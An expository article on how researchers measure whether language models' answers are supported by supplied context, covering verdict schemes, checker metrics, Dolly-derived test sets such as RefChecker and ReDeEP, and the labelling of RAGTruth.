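# Measuring whether instruction-tuned language models' answers are supported by the text they are given

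## What it means for an answer to be supported by the supplied text

In research on language models, faithfulness means that a model's answer is supported by the text it was given. A lawyer might paste in a contract and ask for the termination date, or an editor might paste in a news report and ask for a summary. The answer is faithful if the contract or report supports it, even if the contract or report is itself wrong. Many papers call this property factual consistency, and call unsupported content hallucination.

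Most of the models at issue are instruction-tuned. A language model first learns to predict the next word of web pages and books, which does not by itself make it do what a user asks. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) trained such a model further on more than 60 existing datasets rewritten as instructions, a procedure they called instruction tuning. The survey *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm* (2025) describes the training data as pairs of instructions and expected responses. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI had 40 contractors write good responses and rank the model's own, then used the rankings as a reward signal. Only some instructions come with a text to work from. Summarisation, extraction and question answering from a given passage made up less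 than 9% of the prompts that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues collected from users.

Supplied context is the text in the prompt that the answer should be based on. Its quality can vary, and RefChecker, a tool that checks answers claim by claim, has separate test sets for prompts with no context, noisy context and accurate context. Often a search step fetches the text and adds it to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Lewis and colleagues (2020) proposed RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* as a way to give a model a memory that people can inspect and revise.

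A model's parametric knowledge, which is what it stored in its weights during training, can conflict with the prompt. *Conflicts in Texts* (Liu and Roth, 2025) gives the example of a context that names Matt Garman as chief executive of Amazon Web Services from June 2024, while the model's parametric knowledge has Andy Jassy in that role. A faithful answer would name Garman because the context does.

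### Three verdicts

In this invented example, the context is one sentence: "The bridge opened in 1931 and was rebuilt in 1968 after a flood." Somebody asks about the bridge, and the model answers, "It was rebuilt in 1968, after a fire, and carries 4,000 cars a day." The answer contains three claims, which are the units that a checker (a person or a program) judges.

- The rebuilding in 1968 is **supported**.
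- The fire is **contradicted**, because the context gives a flood.
- The traffic figure is **not mentioned**. Nothing in the context bears on it either way.

Other fields have their own names for these verdicts. Natural language inference, the task of deciding how one text relates to another, uses "entailment", "contradiction" and "neutral". *TRUE* (Honovich et al., 2022), a comparison of methods for checking consistency, lists several more sets of labels, including "supported", "refuted" and "not enough info" from the fact-checking dataset FEVER.

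A supported answer can paraphrase the text or be inferred from it. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) did not count paraphrases, or anything a reader could infer from the document, as hallucinations. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that labels a model's reasoning step by step, also accepts valid deductions from the context, including those that combine facts from several passages. For example, "the bridge was 37 years old when it was rebuilt" is supported if the text gives construction and rebuilding dates 37 years apart, even if the number 37 never appears.

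It is harder to say how much outside knowledge a deduction may use. Maynez and colleagues describe an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of President without connecting the two. A summary that says "President Obama" counts as a hallucination, which many readers would find too strict. Even the label for the fire in the bridge example is slightly uncertain, because a bridge can suffer both a flood and a fire. An annotator who thinks "after" gives only the order of events might choose "not mentioned".

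Leaving out information is a different fault from making unsupported claims. *MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, does not count omissions or refusals as faithfulness failures, because such answers invent nothing. This definition seems right, but under it a model that refuses every question gets a perfect score. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless we also know how much the model answered.

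### Faithful and true

Factuality is agreement with the facts of the world, whatever the context contains. To see how it differs from faithfulness, suppose that the context gives the wrong opening year for the bridge, which actually opened in 1932, and that a traffic count confirms the 4,000 cars.

| | True in the world | False in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the context | "rebuilt in 1968" | "opened in 1931" (repeats the context's error) |
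| Not supported by the context | "carries 4,000 cars a day" | "rebuilt after a fire" |

An answer can even contradict its context and be true, as "opened in 1932" would be here. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. If a model is asked where the games took place according to the document and answers Paris, the answer is true but is still a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

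A measure of support penalises a correct answer if the supplied text does not support it. Honovich and colleagues defend checking against a fixed text as the better-defined task, because judgements of truth in the "real world" depend on the judge's knowledge, values and beliefs. Maynez and colleagues were more lenient about summaries, accepting unsupported additions if they are true, since a good sports report draws on knowledge of the game. But in their tests of 2020 models, over 90% of the additions that did not come from the document were false, and accepting the true ones raised the best system's share of acceptable summaries only from 26.9% to 34.7%. Current models encode far more knowledge, so presumably more of their additions are true, and whether to accept such additions is a more open question now than those figures suggest.

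Whether an answer should be judged by its faithfulness to the supplied text depends on the task. In *When Context Misleads*, Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) gave models the same questions and contexts under two instructions. One was to answer strictly from the context, and the other was to treat the context as possibly misleading and prefer the true answer. When the context is false, the two instructions call for different answers, so faithfulness is the right measure only under the strict one. Their method for steering the model between context and memory recovered the true answer more often than ordinary RAG did, by up to 65.4 percentage points, which suggests that models told to distrust a context often follow it anyway.

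### Intrinsic and extrinsic

Much of the literature sorts hallucinations into "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but papers define these terms differently. The usual definitions come from *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022). Intrinsic content contradicts the source, and extrinsic content can be neither confirmed nor refuted from it. By these definitions, the fire is intrinsic and the traffic figure is extrinsic. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) still uses this distinction.

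The survey took the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" from earlier work, including that of Maynez and colleagues, who defined them slightly differently. For them, an intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document, while an extrinsic one adds material from elsewhere. The fire would probably be extrinsic by that test, since the context mentions no fire, and "rebuilt in 1931" would be intrinsic. Bang and colleagues call anything inconsistent with the input intrinsic, whether the input contradicts it or merely fails to support it, and keep "extrinsic" for content inconsistent with the model's training data. The fire and the traffic figure are both intrinsic under their definition, and the three verdicts avoid this ambiguity between papers.

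### Scoring a checker

Suppose people have judged 100 claims, and a program then judges the same claims. The numbers below are invented.

| People's verdict | Program: supported | Program: contradicted | Program: not mentioned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 70 | 4 | 6 | 80 |
| Contradicted | 2 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Not mentioned | 3 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 75 | 10 | 15 | 100 |

The program gave the verdict "not mentioned" 15 times and was right 7 times, so its **precision** for that verdict is 7/15, or 0.47. People found 10 such claims and the program caught 7 of them, so its **recall** is 0.70. **F1** is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either one is low. It is calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.56 here.

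The same calculation gives an F1 of 0.90 for "supported" and 0.60 for "contradicted". **Macro-F1** is the plain average over the three verdicts, here 0.69, so the 10 contradicted claims count as much as the 80 supported ones. This equal weighting gives a low score to a program that calls every claim supported. Such a program matches the human verdicts on 80 of the 100 claims, close to the 83 for the program in the table, but its macro-F1 is 0.30.

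Many methods return a number for how suspicious an answer looks rather than a verdict. The common measure for these methods is **AUC** (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. If a detector gives two hallucinated answers 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound answers 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the hallucinated answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The curve plots the share of hallucinations caught against the share of sound answers wrongly flagged as the cut-off score changes.

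An AUC is convenient for research because it can be computed without choosing a cut-off, but anyone who uses the detector to flag answers has to choose one. Where hallucinations are rare, a detector with a high AUC can still raise more false alarms than true ones. For this reason, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, also report the area under the precision-recall curve. For a detector that gives every answer the same score, this area equals the share of errors in the data.

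### From summaries to a common benchmark

The task grew largely out of automatic summarisation. Maynez and colleagues took 500 BBC articles and, for each, five one-sentence summaries, four by neural networks and one by the BBC's journalists. Three annotators marked the words that the article did not support. The strict count included only summaries in which all three agreed on at least one word. By that count, more than 70% of each system's summaries contained hallucinations, as did 76.9% of the journalists'. The journalists' summaries were the articles' introductory sentences, which often contained true information that the rest of the article did not repeat. A system trained on such pairs learns to add unsupported information, a danger that Ji and colleagues describe for training data in general.

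The annotations also showed that ROUGE, the standard automatic score, was a poor measure of faithfulness. ROUGE counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary, and its correlation with people's judgements of faithfulness was at most 0.20. An entailment model, a classifier trained to predict whether one text follows from another, reached a correlation of 0.43.

Dialogue researchers had a similar problem with chat systems that were meant to base their replies on a Wikipedia passage, and each group tended to build its own data and metric. Honovich and colleagues converted 11 datasets from summarisation, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrasing into a single format of two texts with a yes-or-no label, and compared 12 metrics. They labelled content "inconsistent" whether the other text contradicted it or didn't mention it. The share of consistent examples ranged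 from 10.2% to 81.6% across datasets, which would have made accuracy hard to compare, so they reported AUC (here multiplied by 100).

An entailment model scored highest, with an average of 81.5. A variant that compares texts sentence by sentence averaged 81.4, and a method that turns the answer into questions and then looks for their answers in the context averaged 80.7. The next best metric scored 72.2, and simple word overlap scored 63.8. Combining the top three methods by averaging their scores for each answer gave 86.0, so their mistakes were partly different. All three did worse on contexts longer than 200 tokens (roughly, words).

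Errors in the human labels can make a good checker look worse than it is. In 80 examples where all three top methods disagreed with the human label, the label was wrong in 35, compared with 10 in a random sample of 100.

The metrics of 2022 are now outdated, but the evaluation design is still in use. *TrueTeacher* (2023) reused the summarisation datasets and the AUC protocol. Agnimo and colleagues used yes-or-no labels and AUC to test 46 measures of a model's uncertainty, partly on RAGTruth, a corpus of model answers in which people marked the unsupported spans.

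### Two things to measure

That last study measures how well detectors work, not which language model is the most faithful. Ouyang and colleagues did measure models, using tasks whose output should contain only information from the input. They found made-up content in 21% of the answers from their instruction-tuned model and in 41% of those from its predecessor, GPT-3 (both long since replaced). Papers often report both kinds of number together. In the work of Maynez and colleagues, for example, the 26.9% of summaries that were faithful is a result for a summariser, and the correlation of 0.43 is a result for a checker.

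The two depend on each other whenever a program does the checking. In the table of 100 claims, the program marks 25 as unsupported (contradicted or not mentioned), while people marked 20. Fifteen of the program's 25 are correct and ten are false alarms. A study that relied on the program would report the model's rate of unsupported claims as 25% instead of 20%. If the program raised only five false alarms, its rate would match the human rate of 20%, but a quarter of the claims it flagged would still be flagged incorrectly.

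## Turning an instruction dataset into a test of support

An instruction-tuning example that comes with a text to work from can also be used to test faithfulness. A researcher gives a model the request and the text, then checks the model's answer against the text, without using the response that a person wrote. Several groups have built test sets from databricks-dolly-15k, a dataset that the software company Databricks released in April 2023. The groups made different choices, and not all of their test sets measure support, although they are often called "Dolly".

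### Fifteen thousand records from one company

Databricks wanted to train a smaller and cheaper alternative to ChatGPT that businesses could build on. According to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), the company asked its 5,000 employees to write questions and answers, summaries, creative prose and anything else that might help train a model. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Free Dolly* that people had written this data, while other instruction-tuned models of the time were trained on data derived from GPT-3. The licence permits both academic and commercial use.

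TensorFlow's catalogue entry *databricks dolly* lists 15,014 records, each with four text fields. The instruction is the request, the context is a text to work from, which can be empty, the response is what the employee wrote, and the category is the type of task. A record about the bridge in the earlier example might have the instruction "When was the bridge rebuilt?", the context "The bridge opened in 1931 and was rebuilt in 1968 after a flood", the response "In 1968" and the category "closed QA".

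Databricks took its categories from the work of Ouyang and colleagues on instruction following: brainstorming, classification, generation, open question answering, closed question answering, information extraction and summarisation. The last three suit a test of support. Closed question answering means answering a question from the supplied text, information extraction means picking out particular items in the text (every date, say), and summarisation means shortening it. A good response to any of these adds nothing to the text, so unsupported content is a fault. Brainstorming, however, requires new content, and open questions test what a model knows about the world.

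"Closed question answering" is easy to confuse with "closed-book question answering", which is nearly the opposite task because the model gets no text and has to answer from memory.

Thousands of people wrote the records quickly, and some were faulty. A correction in Databricks' Hugging Face repository deleted entries whose instruction and response were identical. In other records the context only repeated the response, so a model tested on them would have had the finished answer in its prompt. The correction removed those contexts and moved the records to open question answering.

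### How RefChecker built its test set

*REFCHECKER* (Hu, Ru and colleagues, 2024) introduces three test sets of 100 prompts each to study how hallucination depends on the text a model receives.

- In the zero-context set, the prompt is a bare question from NaturalQuestions, a dataset of questions with answers in Wikipedia. The evidence for checking is a Wikipedia paragraph that the model never sees.
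- In the noisy-context set, the prompt contains a question from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches, and the documents retrieved for it. Some of those documents may be irrelevant.
- In the accurate-context set, the prompt contains a Dolly context followed by its instruction. The records come from the three categories that suit the purpose.

Answers in the noisy and accurate sets are checked against the supplied context, so these sets measure faithfulness. The zero-context set is closer to a test of factuality, using Wikipedia as a proxy for the facts. The employees' responses are not used in the checking.

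"Accurate" here means that the text is relevant and mostly free of noise. Hu, Ru and colleagues screened the NaturalQuestions items for vague questions and poor reference paragraphs, and they chose MS MARCO questions that had a passage marked as containing the answer. They describe no comparable screening of the Dolly records. A Dolly context might therefore contain a factual error, which would not harm a test of faithfulness. It might also lack the information that the instruction asks for, which matters more because the only faithful response is then to say that the information is missing.

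Hu, Ru and colleagues chose the 100 Dolly prompts for difficulty rather than at random. They first drew 1,000 records at random and collected answers from four models: GPT-3.5-Turbo, InstructGPT, Alpaca-7B and Falcon-40B-Instruct. They then had Falcon-40B-Instruct judge every answer, including its own. Each record's hardness score was the share of its four answers that Falcon judged hallucinated, and the 100 records with the highest scores became the test set. The researchers followed the same procedure for the other two sets.

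Falcon was a crude way to measure this. Its prompt contained the context, the question, the answer and the query "Is it fair to say that?" Falcon had to answer no if the claim was "unfactual or biased", and yes if it was factual and respectful. A supported answer with an offensive tone could therefore count towards a record's hardness. The score also had only five possible values, from none of the four answers to all four, so many records must have tied.

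The same four models, plus GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B Chat, then answered the prompts. All seven date from 2023 or earlier and are long out of date. Claude 2 split each answer into short subject-relation-object claims. Six language-processing specialists, trained by the team for the task, labelled each claim as supported, contradicted or not mentioned, and could reject a claim that misrepresented the answer it came from. Across the three sets, they labelled about 11,000 claims from 2,100 answers. Two people labelled 23% of the claims and agreed on 95% of those, but this figure pools all three sets and does not measure agreement on Dolly alone.

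The accurate-context set contributed 3,994 claims from 700 answers, but those answers came from seven models responding to the same 100 prompts. If one context is confusing, all seven models may make errors on it, and those seven errors provide little more evidence about contexts in general than one would.

### What choosing hard cases does to the rates

Selecting hard prompts makes sense because human labelling is slow and a set with few errors is a poor test of whether a checker can find them. Even after the selection, the annotators marked only 368 of the 3,994 Dolly claims as not mentioned. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, give the same reason for enriching their own benchmark by keeping questions where a model's answer shared very few words with the correct one.

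Because the prompts were filtered, the error rates no longer describe ordinary use. Suppose that a model makes an unsupported claim in response to 80 of 1,000 ordinary prompts, a rate of 8%. If the filter keeps 100 prompts and 40 of them are among those 80, the model's rate on the test set will be 40%. If the filter chooses at random, the rate will stay near 8%. The true inflation depends on how good Falcon's judgements were, and it cannot be worked out because people labelled only the answers to the 100 selected prompts.

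Selection can also distort comparisons between models. A record scored high only if GPT-3.5-Turbo, InstructGPT, Alpaca and Falcon did badly on it, as judged by Falcon. GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 had no influence on the selection. The test set may therefore concentrate the weaknesses of the first four models and make them look worse than the other three. Hu, Ru and colleagues report that Llama 2 70B Chat did better than ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-Turbo) in all three settings. That difference could be real, but the selection would also favour Llama 2 in this comparison.

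Despite both problems, the set can still serve its main purpose, which is to compare checkers on the same labelled claims. The hard cases may favour some checkers over others, however, because Falcon's outputs determined which errors were included, and unsupported claims that it tended to miss were less likely to reach the annotators.

### New answers and new labels in ReDeEP

*ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) used the accurate-context set, under the name Dolly (AC), alongside RAGTruth. It proposed a detector that reads a model's internal signals while the model writes, to estimate how much it draws on the context and how much on parametric knowledge. The detector needs access to the model's weights, which rules out GPT-4 and Claude 2. The paper used Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B. None of these is among RefChecker's seven models, which include only the 70-billion-parameter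 version of Llama 2.

The new study reused the prompts but not the human labels. Sun and colleagues employed three annotators with graduate-level qualifications to compare each new answer with its context and decide whether it contained a hallucination. The same three people labelled the Llama 3 answers to RAGTruth prompts. RefChecker's labels apply to single claims, but these apply to whole answers, so an answer with one unsupported detail among ten supported ones counts as hallucinated.

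*ReDeEP* reports no agreement figure for its Dolly (AC) labels. RefChecker's 95% agreement does not apply to these labels, because different people judged different answers in different units. The dataset appendix of *ReDeEP* also doesn't state whether more than one person read each answer, or how the annotators settled disagreements. The labels may well be good, but their consistency limits how high a detector can score on Dolly (AC), and the paper doesn't give enough information to estimate that limit.

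The paper doesn't give the number of labelled Dolly answers either, but we can guess at it from the reported recall figures, since the denominator of a detector's recall is the number of hallucinated answers. Several of the figures for Llama 2 7B fit 58 hallucinated answers (0.1897 is 11/58, for example). Those for Llama 2 13B fit 55 (0.4182 is 23/55), and those for Llama 3 8B fit 41 (0.3902 is 16/41). If each model answered the 100 RefChecker prompts once, about half of the answers contained a hallucination. That rate is weak evidence of how often models hallucinated in ordinary use, even in 2024, because these models were small, are now two or more generations behind, and were answering prompts that other models had already failed.

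A set of 100 answers is also small for comparing detectors, because a share near one half has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. Sun and colleagues had no separate data for tuning and chose their detector's settings by twofold validation, in which each half of the data is used once for tuning and once for testing. That would leave about 50 answers in each half.

### Checking against a person's answer

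Another way to use the dataset is to treat the employee's response as the correct answer. In *LRP4RAG*, Hu, He and colleagues (2024) kept Dolly records from any category with a context of under 2,000 characters, and had two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, answer them. GPT-4 then compared each answer with the employee's response and labelled it normal or hallucinated. (The paper elsewhere gives the limit as 2,000 tokens, which would allow texts roughly four times as long.) The final set has 2,000 answers. For the smaller model, 1,265 were normal and 735 hallucinated, but the team selected samples to balance the two classes, so these proportions are partly their choice.

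Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, followed the same labelling procedure but kept only closed questions. Like *LRP4RAG*, their paper presents a method for tracing which parts of the context contributed to an answer and also evaluates the method on RAGTruth.

Matching a reference answer is different from being supported by a context. Suppose a Databricks employee who knew the bridge had answered "When was the bridge rebuilt?" with "In 1968, with a steel deck". The context mentions the year and the flood but not the steel deck.

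| Model's answer | Compared with the employee's response | Compared with the context |
|---|---|---|
| "In 1968, with a steel deck" | matches | steel deck not mentioned |
| "In 1968, after a flood" | differs | supported |
| "In 1968, after a fire" | differs | fire contradicted |

The two checks agree only on the last answer. The model that recalled the steel deck from its training gets credit for a claim that the context doesn't support, while the model that kept to the context may be penalized. A lenient judge might accept the second answer because the year is right, but might then accept the fire as well. If the employee had written "In 1968, after a flood", a judge might also fail the answer "In 1968" as incomplete, although the context fully supports it.

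The two checks agree most closely when a question has one short answer and the employee took it straight from the text. Closed questions often meet that condition, so the restriction in the 2026 paper is an improvement. Summaries rarely meet it, because two people can summarise the same page faithfully and have few details in common. *LRP4RAG* does not restrict categories, so it does not exclude summaries.

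In *LRP4RAG*, Hu, He and colleagues report that the hallucination rate generally rises with the length of the context, to about 45% near the upper limit, and conclude that overly long contexts can lead to hallucinations. With these labels, it is hard to tell whether that is the reason for the rise. Models may lose track of long texts, but a longer text also offers more correct things to say, and an answer that picks different ones from the employee's would fail the comparison even if it were faithful to the text.

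Hu, Li and colleagues say they copied some results for competing methods from *LRP4RAG*. In their Dolly results, the gaps between LRP4RAG and its nearest rival match those in the 2024 paper to the second decimal place, so those rows were probably copied. If so, the table compares a new method on closed questions with older methods on a mixture of tasks, and part of any difference may come from the questions.

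### One name for several test sets

Three of these papers have a first author named Hu, and two of those three date from 2024. *ReDeEP* cites "Hu et al., 2024" as its source for Dolly data, which refers to RefChecker, by Xiangkun Hu and others. The "Hu et al. (2024)" that the 2026 paper cites for its way of labelling Dolly data is *LRP4RAG*, by Haichuan Hu and others. A reader who follows the wrong citation will mistake GPT-4's comparisons with a reference answer for experts' judgements of support.

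Chen and colleagues add a third confusing label in their review of benchmarks. They list two datasets from RefChecker as "Dolly (AC)" and "Dolly (NC)", where NC stands for noisy context, but the noisy-context set contains no Dolly records. Its questions and documents come from MS MARCO, and Chen and colleagues themselves describe it as a set of web searches. It has 100 prompts with a median context of about 3,000 characters, and 44.5% of the seven models' answers are hallucinated.

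| Name in the literature | Prompts | Who answered | Who labelled, and against what |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker, accurate context | 100 hard Dolly records in three categories | seven models from 2023 or earlier | experts, claim by claim, against the context |
| Dolly (AC) in Sun and colleagues | from RefChecker's accurate-context set | three Llama models | three annotators, whole answers, against the context |
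| Dolly-15k in Hu, He and colleagues | Dolly records with a short context, any category | two Qwen2.5 models | GPT-4, against the employee's response |
| Dolly-15k in Hu, Li and colleagues | closed questions from Dolly | two Qwen2.5 models | GPT-4, against the employee's response |
| Dolly (NC) in Chen and colleagues | 100 hard MS MARCO searches | seven models from 2023 or earlier | experts, claim by claim, against the retrieved documents |

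The misnomer matters when a study uses several benchmarks to show that a method works on varied data. The question-answering part of RAGTruth also comes from MS MARCO, so a detector that does well on both it and "Dolly (NC)" has succeeded twice on the same kind of web-search data. Dolly (AC) would have tested the detector on different material.

Dolly (AC) does fairly well against the seven properties that Chen and colleagues want in a benchmark. Its errors are natural, people labelled them, the answers come from several models, and the subjects vary. It lacks long contexts and has no set of imperfectly labelled training examples, which Chen and colleagues want for studying how label noise affects detectors.

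### Questions that the passage cannot answer

Researchers can avoid both annotators and judges by asking questions whose answer is known to be missing from the text. SQuAD 2.0 is a reading-comprehension dataset in which some questions have no answer in the accompanying passage. Arteaga, Schön and Pielawski (2024), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs*, told a model to reply "I don't know" when the context did not contain the answer. They counted any other reply to an unanswerable question as a faithfulness hallucination.

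The labels follow directly from the dataset and take no extra work. To get useful labels, though, Arteaga and colleagues had to adjust the model's training. They first trained Mistral 7B Instruct further on answerable questions only, but the resulting model never declined to answer and hallucinated on every test question. They then made a third of the training questions unanswerable, which gave a mixture of good and bad replies. For the detection test, they ran 5,000 questions through the model and used 80% of the results to train classifiers and 20% to test them.

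If the question is who designed the bridge and the context is only the sentence about 1931 and 1968, any name is invented and the rule correctly flags it. Read literally, the rule also flags "The text does not name a designer", which is faithful. This was probably rare here, because the model had learned a fixed phrase for declining, but it would be a serious flaw with a current chat model, which might decline in many different ways. The rule also misses answers that contradict the context when the question is answerable, such as "1986" in reply to "When was the bridge rebuilt?"

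The SQuAD 2.0 set measures whether a model abstains when it should. This is one part of faithfulness, and a failure to abstain is probably easier to detect than a wrong detail in an otherwise sound paragraph. Every detection method that Arteaga and colleagues tried exceeded 92% accuracy on the set. When the model had been trained only on answerable questions, the same methods scored between 62% and 63%, so the high scores depended heavily on training the model to say "I don't know".

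### Whether models have seen the test items

Databricks released its dataset for training, and a model trained on the records might reproduce the employees' responses without using the context. Databricks trained Dolly 2.0 on all of the roughly 15,000 records, and the TensorFlow catalogue lists only a training split, so any test set drawn from the dataset consists of Dolly 2.0's training examples. None of the studies described here tested that model.

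There is only indirect evidence about whether the models that they did test had trained on the dataset. InstructGPT dates from 2022, before the records were written, so it cannot have trained on them. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 all came out after the dataset, which was free to download and licensed for commercial use. Oumi, an open-source library for training models, includes a curated version as ready-made fine-tuning data. This availability makes exposure plausible for many later models, but it does not show that any particular model trained on the data. Neither RefChecker nor *ReDeEP* reports a check for overlap.

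Hu, Ru and colleagues used Dolly records to train one part of RefChecker. They fine-tuned a small Mistral model to split answers into claims, using 10,000 questions drawn evenly from their three sources, so about a third came from Dolly. They describe these questions as having no annotations, which suggests that the 100 test prompts were not among them. Any effect on the verdicts should be small, because this model only extracts claims and a separate checker judges them.

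The effect of memorised answers would depend on how the test set is scored. Where GPT-4 compares answers with the employees' responses, a model that recites those responses gets a nearly perfect score. Where people check answers against the context, recitation helps only as far as the employee kept to the text, and a recited detail missing from the context, such as the steel deck, would still count as unsupported. Detectors such as ReDeEP treat heavy use of parametric knowledge as a warning sign, so they might flag a recited answer even when the context fully supports it.

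Changing a small detail in the contexts would help to show whether a model reads them or has memorised the dataset's records. If the passage gives 1978 instead of 1968 as the year the bridge was rebuilt, a model that reads its context should answer 1978, but one that has memorised the record may still answer 1968. Some models will also give the old date because they learned it from other training data, so the test would need invented or obscure subjects, or a comparison with similar passages that were never in the dataset.

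## RAGTruth and other collections of labelled answers

The accurate-context set drawn from Dolly has only 100 prompts, but training a detector takes thousands of labelled answers. A common source is *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which collected 17,790 answers by giving 2,965 prompts to six models. Paid annotators marked the words that the supplied context contradicted or did not support. The marked errors are natural hallucinations, meaning that the models made them while trying to answer. Many other collections contain planted hallucinations, which researchers insert or request on purpose.

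### How people labelled RAGTruth

The prompts cover three tasks. For question answering, Niu and colleagues took 989 questions about daily life from MS MARCO, each with three retrieved passages. For data-to-text writing, they took 1,033 restaurants and nightlife venues from Yelp and asked for an overview of each, based on a structured record (parking, reservations, Wi-Fi and so on) and up to three customer reviews. For summarisation, they used 943 news articles, two thirds of them from CNN and the Daily Mail.

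The first two prompts included an instruction to use only the supplied material. The question-answering prompt also included a fixed sentence for declining to answer when the passages lacked the needed information. The only restriction in the summary prompt was a word limit.

The annotators had degrees in English, communications or a related field and earned $25 an hour. Each screen showed one context with all six models' answers to it. Annotators marked spans (stretches of text) and sorted them into four types:

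- Evident conflict: the record says that a restaurant takes no reservations, and the answer says it does.
- Subtle conflict: the text lists "disparaging" trademarks among those the government can refuse, and the answer has "disqualified" instead.
- Evident baseless information: the record mentions takeaway, and the answer adds delivery.
- Subtle baseless information: the recipe says to stir in onions, and the answer says cooked onions.

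The two kinds of conflict correspond to "contradicted", and the two kinds of baseless information to "not mentioned". Baseless information was more common than conflict, especially in question answering.

In one published example, a model answered a question about how to prepare for an ultrasound. A passage it was given says that 3D scans are best done between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy, and that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The model advised booking a scan between weeks 20 and 32 "for the best pictures". The annotators marked this as an evident conflict, though a quick reader could easily miss it. The passage supports the model's other advice, to wait until week 17 to learn the baby's sex, so the annotators had no reason to mark it.

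Two people labelled each answer independently, and a third reviewed it if they differed considerably. The first two agreed on whether an answer contained any hallucination 91.8% of the time, and they agreed on 78.8% of spans. Two people guessing at random, at the corpus's overall rate of hallucination, would agree on about 51% of answers, so 91.8% is good. But annotators can agree and still be wrong, since both may miss the same error. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy for their own benchmark and found that trained annotators were right about 77% of the time individually, and 89% of the time when two of them agreed.

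### Rates by task and model

People marked at least one span in 43.1% of the answers. The table gives the share for each task and model, calculated from the published counts. (For GPT-4 on question answering the paper prints a count of 48, but its totals only add up with 42, which the table uses.)

| Model | Question answering | Data-to-text writing | News summaries | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 8% | 26% | 6% | 14% |
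| GPT-4 | 4% | 28% | 8% | 14% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 32% | 84% | 22% | 47% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 40% | 95% | 31% | 57% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 52% | 86% | 46% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 38% | 93% | 65% | 66% |
| All six | 29% | 69% | 30% | 43% |

All six models date from 2023, so these rates are out of date. They also depend on how the annotators treated doubtful cases. Some fields in the Yelp records are empty, and models often treat an empty field as "no". Niu and colleagues counted that as baseless information, which is defensible because an empty Wi-Fi field doesn't show whether a bar has Wi-Fi. This convention accounts for 209 of GPT-4's 354 marked spans in data-to-text writing, against 69 of 384 for GPT-3.5. Without those spans, GPT-4 would have 145 and GPT-3.5 would have 315, so GPT-4's slightly worse rate on the task is a poor measure of how much it invents.

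Annotators also marked additions that may well be true, such as the name of a local officer whom the article does not name. About 13.5% of all spans carry a tag for such additions, and another tag identifies the empty fields. Researchers who want a more lenient standard can therefore filter out spans with either tag, which few other collections allow.

### From marked words to one label per answer

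Many detectors give a whole answer a single score, so researchers reduce the marked spans to a single label. They usually label an answer hallucinated if it contains at least one marked span of any type. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) applies this rule to the question-answering part and acknowledges that the rule discards the severity and type of each error. *LettuceDetect* (2025) keeps the positions of the spans but also drops the four types.

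Under the rule, a minor error such as "cooked onions" counts as much as an invented divorce, and an answer with one error counts the same as an answer with several. In data-to-text writing, Llama 2 13B produced about eight times as many marked spans as GPT-4 (2,803 against 354), but only about three times as many hallucinated answers.

Long answers are also at a disadvantage because they offer more chances for an error, and Niu and colleagues found more marked spans in longer answers. Counting errors by claim can change how models compare. In *Verify with Caution* (2025), Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B both have a claim-level error rate of 13.5% on RAGTruth's CNN and Daily Mail summaries. Under the answer-level rule, Mistral does much worse across all the news summaries, at 65% against Llama's 46%. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures cover slightly different articles.

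A label also describes one answer, not how a model usually responds to the prompt. RAGTruth has one answer from each model for each prompt, and *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) points out that the same model might usually answer the same prompt without hallucinating. This matters little for a detector that reads the finished answer, but more for one meant to predict, from the prompt or the model's state, whether the model is about to hallucinate.

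### Errors that the annotators missed

Two later projects relabelled parts of RAGTruth and found many more hallucinations. Blue Guardrails' *ragtruth-plus-plus*, usually written RAGTruth++, covers 408 answers from the question-answering and summary parts of the test set. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two annotators reviewed each answer independently and that the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865.

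The tenfold rise may not hold for the whole corpus. The 408 answers were probably not typical, since they originally had about 0.2 labelled spans each, roughly half the average for those two tasks. Yu and colleagues relabelled nearly the whole test set, 2,675 answers across all three tasks, and found 3.1 times as many spans and 1.68 times as many hallucinated answers. The original annotators had marked nothing in 676 of the answers now labelled as hallucinated. If the reviewers removed few of the old labels, the share of hallucinated answers rose from about 37% to about 62%.

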